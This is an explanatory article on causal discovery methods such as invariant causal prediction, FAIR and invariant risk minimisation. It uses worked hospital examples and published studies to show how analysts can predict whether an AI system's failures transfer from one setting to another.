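# Using causal discovery across contexts to predict whether an AI failure will transfer

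## What it means for a failure to transfer, and the causal terms needed

Causal discovery is a family of statistical methods for inferring from data which variables affect which. By applying these methods to data from several settings at once, analysts can predict whether an AI system that fails in one setting will fail in the same way in another. A *context* is any setting where people use or test the system, such as a hospital, a country, a user group or an interface. Researchers also call it an environment, domain or site. The *source context* is where somebody has studied the failure, and the *target context* is where they want to apply the conclusion.

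We compare several source contexts to find the conditions that lead to failure in the same way in all of them, and we expect those conditions to do the same in the target. A condition that leads to failure in five quite different hospitals is more likely to be involved in how the failure happens than one that does so in a single hospital, where the link may reflect something peculiar to that hospital.

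In a well-known medical imaging study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays and tested them across three American hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the networks did better on new X-rays from the systems that had supplied the training data than on X-rays from outside. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one system and in about 1% of those from the other two. Networks could also identify an X-ray's hospital system from the image alone, almost without error, so they could raise their scores by detecting the hospital system instead of the disease. Zech and colleagues tested this by resampling the training data. When the two training systems had equal pneumonia rates, performance held up in the third. When the rates differed tenfold, scores rose on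 new data from the training systems but not on data from the third.

The problem persists in newer networks. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 82 studies, describes imaging models as frequently failing when they are moved between hospitals, scanners and populations.

### Two questions in one

Asking whether a failure transfers can mean asking whether the system's failure rate will be about the same in the target as in the source. It can also mean asking whether a *trigger*, an observable condition that raises the probability of failure, will also raise it in the target, and by as much. People often ask both questions at once, but the answer can be yes to one and no to the other.

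In an invented example, two hospitals run the same X-ray software. Some images come from a portable scanner (D=1). These images are blurred (B=1) more often than other images, and the software fails more often on blurred images. The *failure variable* F is 1 when the software gets a case wrong and 0 otherwise.

| Share of images | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From a portable scanner (D=1) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
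| Blurred (B=1), among portable images | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Blurred, among other images | 0.125 | 0.3 |
| Blurred, among all images | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Failure (F=1), among blurred images | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Failure, among sharp images | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Failure, among all images | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The last row follows from the three above it. The failure rate is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10 in Hospital 1 and 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20 in Hospital 2. The rate doubles even though blur has the same effect on failure in both hospitals. A manager who looks only at the rate might send the software back to its developer, when checking the scanners would be the cheaper remedy.

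The opposite case is easier to miss. Suppose the software at Hospital 3 fails on 10% of images, whether they are blurred or sharp. Its overall failure rate is the same as at Hospital 1, but blur no longer triggers the failure.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, quantify the two questions by splitting a change in a model's error into a part that comes from different inputs and a part that comes from a different error rate on the same inputs. In their running example, a model predicts employment from demographic data with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Accuracy may be lower because Maryland has more people of the kinds the model already found hard, or because people with the same demographics have different chances of being employed there. Giving the hard West Virginia cases more weight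 in training might fix the first problem, while the second may need new data from Maryland.

To make the split, Cai and colleagues need a mix of inputs on which they can compare both places fairly. They build one that gives weight to each input value in proportion to pq/(p+q), where p and q are its frequencies in source and target. For blur in the invented hospitals the formula gives a mix with 36% blurred images, on which either hospital's failure rate would be 0.14. The total rise of 0.10 then breaks into three steps:

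- from Hospital 1's own images to the shared mix: 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04
- from Hospital 1's failure rates to Hospital 2's, on the shared mix: 0.14 − 0.14 = 0
- from the shared mix to Hospital 2's own images: 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06

The zero in the middle means that the trigger transfers perfectly. The other two terms account for the whole rise in the rate.

Data from real hospitals are rarely this clean. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested one commercial product on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, without retraining it or changing its settings. The share of patients with atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) ranged from 1.7% to 27.6% between hospitals, while the share of those cases that the software caught ranged only from 56% to 68%. This resembles the invented example,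 with very different inputs and a fairly steady response. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the catch rate ranged from 43% to 86%. The response seems to have changed, but the test for a difference between hospitals gave p = 0.25, so the variation could be due to chance. Basar and colleagues decline to attribute the differences between hospitals to any particular cause, which seems right given how few positive cases there were for several findings.

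### Where a failure comes from

A failure depends on three things: the inputs, the system's response to them, and the standard that makes a response wrong. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, name several ways these can change when a system moves to a new setting. A population shift is a change in the mix of patients, such as their ages or diets. An acquisition shift is a change in the scanner or imaging protocol, as when a developer trains a tumour-outlining model on high-resolution 3-tesla scans and a clinic runs it on ordinary 1.5-tesla ones. Both alter the inputs. An annotation shift alters the standard. Senior radiologists at one centre and trainees at another may label the same image differently, so the same response may count as correct at one centre and as a failure at the other.

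If nobody has changed the software, its response to a fully specified input is the same everywhere, and establishing this doesn't require causal discovery. A fully specified input includes everything the software receives, which for an X-ray reader means every pixel and setting, and for a language model means the whole conversation, the hidden instructions and the sampling settings. If the system answers partly at random, the probabilities of its answers are the same everywhere.

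Nobody can do much with it either. Two hospitals will almost never produce the same X-ray pixel for pixel, so a table of failures by exact image from one hospital is silent about the other. In statistical terms the two sets of images have no common *support*, the range of values that actually occurs in a context's data. Hospitals therefore record coarse features such as "blurred image", and for coarse features the guarantee lapses. The probability of failure on a blurred image is an average over all the particular images x that count as blurred:

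P(F=1 | B=1, context) = Σₓ P(F=1 | x, context) × P(x | B=1, context)

Unchanged software fixes the response in the first factor, but the standard of correctness in that factor can still differ between contexts. The second factor is the mix of blurred images a context produces, which does not depend on the software. The claim that blur carries a failure probability of 0.30 in both hospitals is therefore empirical. It requires that blurred images in Hospital 2 be about as hard on average as those in Hospital 1, and that both hospitals judge errors by the same standard.

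The claim can easily be false. Suppose the software fails on 40% of images blurred by patient movement and 20% of those blurred by a worn detector. A hospital with equal numbers of each will record a 30% failure rate for images labelled "blurred". A hospital where movement causes 90% of the blurred images will record 38%, even though the software and the database label are the same.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts how experimenters used diets to raise or lower patients' total cholesterol, and some found that a higher total led to more heart disease while others found that it led to less. The effect varied between experiments because total cholesterol combines low-density lipoprotein, which harms the heart, and high-density lipoprotein, which protects it. Two diets could therefore raise the total equally and have opposite effects on heart disease.

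The mix of inputs is even harder to specify for language models. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that a model's inputs may depend on the users' choices, the model's own earlier responses, the interface design and the surrounding workflow. A feature such as "long conversation" may cover quite different conversations in a customer-service window and in a programming tool.

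Defining a feature more finely makes it more plausible that the failure probability is stable across contexts, but it leaves fewer cases that both contexts share, and there is no formula for choosing how finely to define it.

### The causal vocabulary

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For the two hospitals it is D → B → F. It can be hard to tell which way an arrow should point. For images and labels, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had edited the image first. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would have been, so the arrow runs from image to outline, but no arrow runs from the image to a biopsy's laboratory result, because the edit would not have changed it.

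The *causal parents* of a variable are its direct causes. Blur (B) is the only parent of failure (F), so the scanner (D) affects failure only through blur. The scanner still matters, even though the software never receives D as an input. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), which divides a change in performance among the distributions that shifted, warns that the root cause can be a variable outside the model's input.

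A variable's *mechanism* is its probability distribution given its parents. The mechanism of F is the pair of probabilities 0.30 and 0.05. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) write each variable as a function of its parents and a noise term, here F := f(B, U), where U stands for everything else that affects whether the failure occurs. They assume that the noise terms of different variables are independent.

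Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. In the example, F is independent of D given B, so a blurred image fails with probability 0.30 whether or not it came from a portable scanner. The graph and the independent noise terms together imply that, given its parents, each variable is independent of every variable it does not affect, directly or through others. This general rule is called the causal Markov condition.

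The *causal factorisation* uses this rule to break the joint distribution of all the variables into mechanisms:

P(D, B, F) = P(D) × P(B | D) × P(F | B)

The probability that an image comes from a portable scanner, is blurred and leads to a failure is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.03 in Hospital 1, and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.135 in Hospital 2. Only the first two factors differ between the hospitals.

We can also factorise the chain backwards, as P(F) × P(B | F) × P(D | B), and get the same joint probabilities, but then all three factors change between hospitals. From Hospital 1 to Hospital 2, the failure rate rises from 0.10 to 0.20, the share of failures that involve blur from 0.6 to 0.9, and the share of blurred images that come from a portable scanner from 0.5 to 0.75. An analyst with only these numbers would conclude that the hospitals have nothing in common, because what stays the same is visible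 only when the factors follow the causal arrows.

An *intervention* replaces one or more mechanisms and leaves the rest unchanged. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its parents. For example, if technicians retake every blurred image until it is sharp, B is always 0 and the failure rate falls to 0.05 in both hospitals. A soft intervention changes the variable's probabilities given its parents but keeps its dependence on them. For example, a steadier portable scanner might blur half its images instead of nine in ten. A change of context can also count as an intervention, even if nobody intended it as one.

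*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) adds a variable for the context itself to the graph. A *context arrow* from it to another variable means that the other variable's mechanism may differ between contexts, and the absence of an arrow means that the mechanism is the same. The invented example has context arrows into D and B and none into F. Real changes often involve several context arrows at once. The paper's example is a new imaging device that produces different-looking images and also reaches a different group of patients.

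A *hidden common cause*, an unrecorded variable that affects two or more recorded ones, is a common source of error. Suppose very sick patients cannot hold still, which blurs the image, and also have lungs that are harder to read. If nobody records severity, part of the 0.30 is due to severity, and the figure can change in a hospital where severity and blur are related differently. *Learning Robust Models Using the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Müller, Schmier and colleagues, 2020) shows that such a variable can make the outcome depend on the context even after the analyst accounts for all the recorded parents.

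### Why most mechanisms should stay put

Data from source contexts alone cannot support a claim about an unexamined context. Müller and colleagues call the general problem unsolvable because the new context could differ from the old ones in any way. Prediction therefore requires a limit on the differences, which in this literature comes from the *principle of independent causal mechanisms*. Under this principle, the process behind the data consists of separate modules, one mechanism per variable, and changing one module leaves the others unchanged.

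Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the principle with weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have stations at different altitudes, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between the countries. The distribution of temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the same physics produces it. The distribution of altitude at a given temperature lacks this stability. From the principle they derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. This gives a forecaster grounds for optimism about a new hospital, because most of the mechanisms there may be unchanged.

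The idea comes from econometrics. In the 1930s and 1940s, Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo looked for relations that still hold when other relations in the system change, a property economists came to call autonomy. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, states the modern version as a proposition. If a change of context leaves the equation for the outcome unchanged, then the distribution of the outcome given its direct causes is the same in every such context. The proof is trivial, as Bühlmann says, and the difficulty lies in establishing that a change of context does leave the equation unchanged.

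Autonomy always holds relative to some set of changes, as *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) stresses. A mechanism that stays the same under a new scanner may change under a new grading policy. The same paper recalls the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that a relation estimated under one policy can fail under the next because people change their behaviour in response. *Causal Inference* (2025) derives the principle of independent mechanisms from two assumptions, independent errors and autonomy itself, so the principle is a working assumption, and how often it holds for AI failures is an empirical question. Moving to a new context can also add or remove arrows in the causal graph, which is a more serious break than a change in the numbers attached to existing arrows.

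One medical test gives mixed evidence on sparsity, the hypothesis that most mechanisms stay the same across contexts. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on American patients to classify skin conditions from photographs, then applied it to 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. Their graph had three parts (demographics, skin condition and image), and their tests found a context arrow into every one, which seems to count against sparsity. The changes look sparser when those parts are broken down further. The two groups of patients differed in age but hardly in sex, and only three of 27 categories of skin condition differed significantly in frequency after adjustment for age and sex. The data may have been too few to reveal smaller differences in the other 24. Still, how sparse a change appears depends a good deal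 on how finely the analyst draws the graph.

Haavelmo's insight was that the distribution of an outcome, given its direct causes, should stay the same across contexts. Someone who must decide about the next hospital usually has no trustworthy causal graph, only records of failures in a few places. They need to work backward and infer the causes from what stayed the same. According to Bühlmann, nobody pursued that inference until Peters and colleagues did in 2016.

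## Finding the conditions that predict failure in the same way in every context

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the search for causes among stable relationships into a procedure with an error guarantee, called *invariant causal prediction*. The target can be any variable. Here it is the failure variable F, and the features are whatever is recorded about each case in the contexts.

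An *invariant set* is a set of features given which the probability of failure is the same in every context. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every subset of the features, including the empty set.
2. For each subset S, test the hypothesis that P(F=1 | S) is equal in all contexts, at a significance level α such as 5%.
3. Drop the subsets for which the test rejects the hypothesis.
4. Output the features that belong to every remaining subset.

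For the empty set, the hypothesis is simply that all contexts have the same overall failure rate.

The last step is needed because several sets can be invariant at once. In the invented hospitals, blur alone is an invariant set, and so is blur together with scanner type, since the scanner adds nothing to a prediction that already uses blur. According to *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026), if the contexts differ in the right ways, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the causal parents of the target and none of its *descendants*, the variables that the target affects directly or through others. The causal parents are then the smallest invariant set, and the only features that all the invariant sets share.

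The analyst doesn't need to have a causal graph or to know which features differ between the contexts or why. This makes the method suitable for AI failures, because people usually know that two contexts, such as two hospitals, differ but can't list all the differences.

### Why the output contains only causes

Write S* for the set of causal parents of F. The proof by Peters and colleagues is short:

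- F has the same mechanism in every context, so the hypothesis for S* is true.
- The test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, so S* remains with probability at least 1 − α.
- If S* remains, it is one of the sets in the intersection, and an intersection cannot contain anything that one of its sets lacks.

Hence P(output ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α. At α = 5%, the output contains only causal parents at least 95% of the time. The procedure may run thousands of tests, but it needs no multiple-testing correction because the guarantee depends only on the test of S*. As long as that test does not reject S*, a wrong decision about another set can change how many causes the output includes without adding any non-causes.

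Only the first step depends on causal assumptions. No context arrow may point into F, so the hospitals must run the same software and judge its errors by the same standard. No hidden common cause, such as the unrecorded severity of illness described earlier, may link F to the features. Failures must not affect the features, as they would if technicians retook the images the software got wrong. The analyst must not define the contexts by the failures or their consequences, for example by treating cases with and without a complaint as two contexts.

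When one of these assumptions is false, S* may no longer be invariant. Peters and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. If no other set is invariant either, then with enough data the test rejects every set and the procedure names no causes, which is unhelpful but not false. If some other set is invariant, the output can include a feature that isn't a direct cause, though under further assumptions that feature will be an indirect cause and never a consequence of failure. They also suggest a looser test, in which a set passes if it is invariant in all but a fixed number of contexts. With twelve hospitals, allowing one exception would tolerate a hospital whose radiologists grade more strictly, even if nobody knows which hospital it is.

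### Testing the two hospitals

The example has two features, scanner type (D) and blur (B), which give four subsets. Portable images fail at a rate of 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175 in Hospital 1 and 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.275 in Hospital 2. Other images fail at rates of 0.081 in Hospital 1 and 0.125 in Hospital 2. Scanner type alone is not an invariant set because these rates differ between hospitals, but {B} and {B, D} are invariant.

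Whether a test can detect this depends on the number of cases. A standard chi-squared statistic for comparing two failure rates is

(difference in rates)² / [pooled rate × (1 − pooled rate) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in the two hospitals. With 500 cases per hospital and exactly the expected number of failures, the statistic for the empty set is 0.10² / (0.15 × 0.85 × 0.004) = 19.61. For {D}, the analyst compares the hospitals separately on portable images (100 cases against 250) and on other images (400 against 250), gets 3.85 and 3.33, and adds them.

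| Set | Rejected at 5% if above | Statistic, 500 cases per hospital | Statistic, 100 cases per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 3.84 | 19.61 | 3.92 |
| {D} | 5.99 | 7.18 | 1.44 |
| {B} | 5.99 | 0 | 0 |
| {B, D} | 9.49 | 0 | 0 |

With 500 cases per hospital, the test rejects the empty set and {D}. The remaining sets, {B} and {B, D}, share only B, so the output is {B}, which is correct. With 100 cases per hospital, the test still rejects the empty set but no longer rejects {D}. Since {B} and {D} have nothing in common, the output is empty.

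Blur raises the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.30 in both hospitals whatever the sample size, so an empty output is not evidence that nothing transfers. The analyst can learn more from the list of remaining sets than from their intersection. In the small sample, every remaining set contains blur or scanner type, which narrows the search for a trigger and suggests what data to collect next.

A set can also survive the test without being invariant. {D} survived in the small sample even though failure rates on portable images differ by ten percentage points between hospitals. An analyst who assumed {D} was invariant would pool the hospitals and expect about 25% of portable images to fail at any hospital, but the true rate would be near 5% at one whose new portable scanners hardly ever blur. The consolidation results of Basar and colleagues have the same problem with real patients, because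 even a wide gap between hospitals in those results could have been due to chance.

These calculations used expected counts, but the counts in real samples vary. Even with 500 cases per hospital, the test would reject {D} in only about two samples out of three, and with 100, in about one in six. An 80% chance of rejection takes roughly 670 cases per hospital, even though this problem has only two yes-or-no features and a large difference between the hospitals. One response is to use a Bayesian analysis, which can weigh the evidence for invariance as well as the evidence against it. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) develops a probabilistic version of invariant prediction along these lines.

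### When the features are continuous

With a few yes-or-no features, the analyst can compare failure rates across contexts for each combination of features, without assuming anything about the shape of the relationship. Numeric features such as age, image sharpness or prompt length require a model. For a binary outcome, Peters and colleagues suggest fitting one model, such as a logistic regression, to the pooled data from all contexts. The analyst then subtracts the predicted probability of failure from each outcome and tests whether the average difference is the same in every context. This test is quick, but it can miss a change that raises failures among some cases and lowers them among others.

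A more flexible model helps only if the test keeps its stated error rate, because the proof above depends on that rate. Patel notes that no nonparametric test of conditional independence is valid for every distribution, and shows that reasonable choices can perform very badly. Patel applied several tests to the true causal parents in simulations with ten features, five contexts and 2,000 cases. The parents are invariant by construction, so a test at the 5% level should reject them in about 5% of runs. A test that grouped cases by their predicted outcome rejected them in 24% to 50% of runs, depending on how the causes produced the outcome. The generalised covariance measure rejected them almost always.

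The problem comes from the same differences between contexts that the method relies on. If one hospital's patients are mostly old and another's mostly young, few cases match closely on age, and matching them loosely makes the age difference look like a difference in failure. Patel's preferred test groups cases by the features themselves, and its false rejection rate was between 6% and 9%, but this grouping reduced the test's power. When Patel added a consequence of the target to the true causes, which makes the set non-invariant, the test rejected the set in only 28% of runs.

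Patel ran a harder simulation with 1,000 features, of which four were causes. A first step cut the candidates to ten. At a sample size of 500, the test accepted on average 25 of the 210 possible sets of four, and these sets had no feature in common, so the output was empty. At 1,000, the output contained 0.38 false causes on average, because the test sometimes rejected the set of true causes, and the guarantee does not hold when that happens. At 2,000, the test accepted four sets, and the output contained 41% of the true causes and no false ones. These figures are rough because Patel ran only eight simulations per sample size.

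### What the contexts must supply

Collecting more cases does not help when the contexts are too alike. If two hospitals have the same share of blurred images, they also have the same failure rate. The empty set is then invariant, so the output is empty however many cases the analyst collects. The output is also always empty when there is only one context. Peters and colleagues show that adding contexts never shrinks the set of causes that unlimited data would identify, and may enlarge it, provided the mechanism of F stays the same in the new contexts.

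An analyst with records from one hospital can still create contexts by splitting the records on something that failures do not affect, such as the month of the scan. The guarantee still holds after the split, but the months may be too similar for the analysis to reveal anything.

The contexts must also separate each cause from the features that accompany it. Suppose Hospital 2 had more portable scanners than Hospital 1, but each type of scanner blurred images at the same rate in both. Portable images would then fail 17.5% of the time in both hospitals. Scanner type and blur would each be an invariant set, so the output would be empty at any sample size. We can tell that scanner type is a stand-in for blur because the link between them actually differs between the hospitals. Ten hospitals that bought the same scanner model might be no more useful than two.

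A cause can also vary without visibly affecting the outcome. Patel gives the example of a response that saturates. If the software already fails on nearly every blurred image, poor exposure can't make it fail much more often on those images, so the data provide little evidence about exposure. In Patel's simulations, as variation in the causes became less informative, the overlap between the procedure's output and the true set of causes (1 for a perfect match) fell from 0.41 to 0.15 and then to 0.03. The output shrank towards the empty set rather than filling up with wrong answers.

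A quirk that all the source contexts share is more dangerous, because it can produce a confident output that is wrong for the target. The previous section described two kinds of blur, one from patient movement and one from a worn detector. If every source hospital happens to have equal numbers of each, {B} passes every test, but the failure rate it gives is too low for a target hospital where movement causes most of the blur. The procedure has correctly identified a cause, but the failure probability depended on a mix that never varied across the sources. The 95% guarantee covers which features are causes in the source contexts. Applying the failure probability to a new context also requires assuming that the mechanism of F is the same there, which source data cannot test.

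### The cost of searching

The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, from 32,768 for fifteen features to about 10²¹ for seventy. Peters and colleagues describe ways to run fewer tests. If the empty set is not rejected, the output must be empty and the search can stop. An analyst who assumes that at most three of fifty features are causes needs only 20,876 tests. The analyst can also start by discarding features that don't help predict the target. If that screening keeps all the causes with probability 1 − α, the guarantee weakens only to 1 − 2α.

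These savings depend on extra assumptions or favourable data, and no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* for a deliberately easy version of the task. There are two contexts, only linear prediction matters, and the analyst knows every variance and covariance exactly, so there is no sampling error. The task is only to decide whether any set of features has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both contexts.

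Gu and colleagues' proof converts 3SAT puzzles into invariance problems. In 3SAT, the solver must set variables to true or false so that every clause, a list of three terms, contains at least one true term. Each clause can be satisfied in seven ways, and the proof creates one feature for each way, plus one for the whole puzzle, so a puzzle with k clauses has 7k + 1 features. The covariances are chosen so that a set of features is invariant only if it contains one way of satisfying each clause and no two of those ways contradict each other. Finding an invariant set therefore solves the puzzle, and since 3SAT is NP-hard, so is finding the set. The problem remains hard when at most one such set exists, and when an approximate answer would do.

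This result covers the worst case, with covariances built to be difficult. A hospital's table of fifteen features poses no computational problem. But the result means that fast methods for hundreds of features must rely on some structure in the data, and the analyst should ask what that structure is. *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) replaces the subset search with a continuous optimisation problem. Gu and colleagues fit a single regression to all the data and penalise each feature by how much its predictive effect varies between contexts. The simplest version examines one feature at a time, which is enough if the true causes are uncorrelated. Allowing for correlated causes means examining larger groups of features, which takes more computation.

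Their method also has a setting for how heavily to penalise variation, because an invariant model can predict worse than an ordinary one. In their example, a model must tell cows from camels, and the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of the pictures from one context and 70% from another. An invariant model ignores the background, which is safest if the match might disappear or reverse, but wastes information in any new context where the background still matches more than half the time.

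### FAIR

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, replace the separate tests with a contest between neural networks. They call the method FAIR, for Focused Adversarial Invariance Regularized estimation. One network predicts the target from a subset of the features, which it selects during training. For each context, another network receives the same subset and tries to predict the errors that the first network makes there. If it can, then the shared prediction does not suit that context, and the first network pays a penalty. With ideal opponents, the first network minimises

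prediction error + (γ/2) × Σ over contexts of the average of (shared prediction − context's own average outcome given the same features)²

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. For a failure variable the average outcome is the probability of failure, so the penalty compares the same quantities as the hospital tests did. With equal numbers of cases from the two hospitals, the best shared prediction for a portable image from scanner type alone is 0.246. The hospitals' own rates are 0.175 and 0.275, so the penalty is positive. Predictions from blur, 0.30 and 0.05, match both hospitals exactly and incur none.

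Training adjusts a gate between 0 and 1 for each feature, so the method doesn't need to list every subset of features. In simulations with 70 features and two contexts, Gu and colleagues recovered the effects of the causes almost as accurately as if they had known the causes in advance. This took several thousand cases per context and a second fitting step. They describe the training itself as highly unstable.

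Another difference is that FAIR looks for the invariant set that predicts best, whereas invariant causal prediction keeps only the variables that all invariant sets share. This matters when a consequence of the target depends on it in the same way in every context. Suppose staff in both invented hospitals file a correction slip for 80% of the software's failures and, by mistake, for 2% of its correct answers. Blur and the slip then form an invariant set that predicts failure much better than blur alone. FAIR would select both, although the intersection of the invariant sets would still be {B}.

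Gu and colleagues call the features that FAIR selects "pragmatic direct causes". These are the target's true causes, any of its direct effects that the observed changes of context leave undisturbed, and the other causes of those effects. Predictions from them remain valid in a new context as long as it changes only features that already changed among the source contexts. Otherwise the predictions can go wrong, as they do with the slip. In the source hospitals, a blurred image without a slip has an 8% chance of being a failure, but in a new hospital where busy staff file slips for only 40% of failures, the chance is 21%. One source hospital with different filing habits would have been enough to reveal that the slip's relationship to failure varies between hospitals.

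Gu and colleagues compared the two approaches on a physical device with known causes, a tunnel containing a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and several light sensors. They tried to find the causes of one sensor's reading among eleven variables. The true causes are the three colour intensities and the two polariser angles. They used 1,000 measurements from normal operation and 1,000 from a second context in which the experimenters had disturbed the other sensors. Over 100 trials, a nonlinear version of invariant causal prediction selected no variables, while FAIR with neural networks recovered the five causes. A linear version of FAIR missed the polariser angles because brightness depends on them through a squared cosine.

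However, the experiment favoured FAIR. Nothing that affects the target sensor differed between the two contexts, so the sensor's readings had the same distribution in both, and the empty set of predictors was invariant. Invariant causal prediction should therefore return no variables, even with unlimited data. FAIR could succeed because the only one of the eleven variables that the target affects had changed between contexts, which ruled that variable out as a predictor.

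### Images and text

All these methods start from a table whose columns could be causes. The individual pixels of an image or words of a text usually can't serve as those columns, since no single pixel makes something a picture of a cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning the features and the invariance together. A network turns each input into a *representation*, a list of numbers, and a simple classifier makes predictions from it. The aim is to find a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every context. If grass goes with cows in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from another, the best weight to put on grass differs between the countries, so a representation that includes grass fails the requirement.

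Checking this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every context at each step of training. Arjovsky and colleagues use a shortcut. They multiply the network's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measure how quickly the error in each context would change if w moved slightly. If 1 is already the best value in that context, the rate of change is zero. Training minimises

Σ over contexts of [error + λ × (rate of change of error with w, at w = 1)²]

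where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" describes a test in which ordinary training should fail. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is 5 or higher. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that read every digit correctly would score only 75%. Each digit is also red or green, and its colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training context, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test. A model that uses colour alone therefore scores higher in training than one that reads every digit correctly, but scores only 10% in the test.

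For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance in the training contexts extends to all others if there are at least d − r + d/r sufficiently varied training contexts, where d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent dimensions in the representation. With 500 inputs and r = 10, that is 540 contexts, although two or three were enough in their experiments. They had no comparable theorem for nonlinear networks.

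Later work criticised invariant risk minimisation, including 2021 papers by Rosenfeld and colleagues and by Kamath and colleagues. Gu and colleagues cite both papers when they write that the method's improvement over ordinary training is unclear. They add that it needs at least as many contexts as inputs, even for linear models. Patel summarises the critiques as saying that the penalty does not necessarily capture the invariance it is meant to represent, that the method performs worse when its assumptions don't hold, and that other researchers often could not reproduce its gains. Gu and colleagues offer an intuition for why the penalty is weak. True invariance requires every coefficient to agree between two contexts, but they suggest that invariant risk minimisation is more like requiring only that the coefficients have the same sum, which very different models can satisfy.

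Gu and colleagues compared FAIR, which imposes the stricter requirement, with invariant risk minimisation on pictures of water birds and land birds. A pre-trained network had reduced each picture to 500 features. In the first training context, 95% of water birds appeared against water and 90% of land birds against land. In the second, the figures were 75% and 70%, and in the test pictures only 2% of either kind had the matching background. FAIR performed almost as well as a model trained on pictures whose backgrounds carried no information about the bird. Invariant risk minimisation did worse than an ordinary regression fitted to the second context alone.

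FAIR succeeded here by choosing among features that another network had supplied, with 50,000 pictures in each context. If it also had to learn the features, it would again need many contexts. Gu and colleagues state that even a linear representation with r dimensions requires at least r contexts, and conjecture that for sufficiently flexible representations no finite number may be enough. A developer with failure reports from four hospitals is therefore better off recording a few plausible triggers, such as blur, than trying to learn invariant features from the raw images.

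## Learning a causal graph from several contexts at once

For the two invented hospitals, invariant causal prediction lists only blur as a cause of failure. The manager of Hospital 2 may also want to know why 60% of its images are blurred, compared with 20% at Hospital 1. A full causal graph can explain this difference, which a list of causes can't. Its context arrows into scanner type (D) and blur (B) show that Hospital 2 differs from Hospital 1 in which scanners it uses and how often each type blurs an image.

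The analyst can also use the graph to estimate how much each difference adds to the failure rate. If Hospital 1 used portable scanners for half its images, as Hospital 2 does, and the blur rate for each scanner type stayed the same, 31% of its images would be blurred and its failure rate would rise from 0.10 to about 0.13. If it instead kept its mix of scanners but each type blurred images as often as in Hospital 2, 42% would be blurred and the failure rate would be about 0.16. Both changes together would give 0.20. Hospital 2 would therefore reduce failures more by lowering its blur rate for each scanner type to Hospital 1's level than by cutting its use of portable scanners to Hospital 1's level.

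### Pooling the data

Many discovery algorithms expect a single dataset. Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, found a simple way to apply them to several datasets. The analyst stacks the data from all contexts in one table, adds one or more columns that describe the context, and runs a standard algorithm. A context column might hold the hospital's name, the time of day or the patient group. The analyst doesn't need to know in advance which variables a change of context affects, because the algorithm searches for arrows from the context columns just as it searches for arrows between the other variables.

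A randomised drug trial is the simplest case. In the pooled table, one column records the coin flip that assigned each patient to drug or placebo, and another records the outcome. If the outcome depends on the coin flip, the treatment affects it. Analysing the two groups separately would not show this effect, since everyone within a group had the same treatment. Invariant causal prediction is another special case.

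A common type of algorithm starts by linking every pair of columns, then deletes the link between any two that are independent, either outright or given some of the other columns. In the invented example's pooled table, where C is the hospital, C and F are independent given B, and so are D and F. The algorithm therefore deletes the links C–F and D–F and keeps C–D, C–B, D–B and B–F.

The next step is to find the direction of each link. Neither the scanner nor the blur can change which hospital an image comes from, so both links from hospital (C) point away from it. If the arrow between blur (B) and failure (F) ran from failure to blur, hospital and failure would both be causes of blur, and two causes of the same effect usually become dependent once the effect is known. But hospital and failure are independent given blur, so the arrow must run from blur to failure. The link between scanner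 type and blur stays undirected because hospital has an arrow into both. The analyst can use common sense to direct it from scanner type to blur, since technicians choose the scanner before the image exists.

### What the context columns must satisfy

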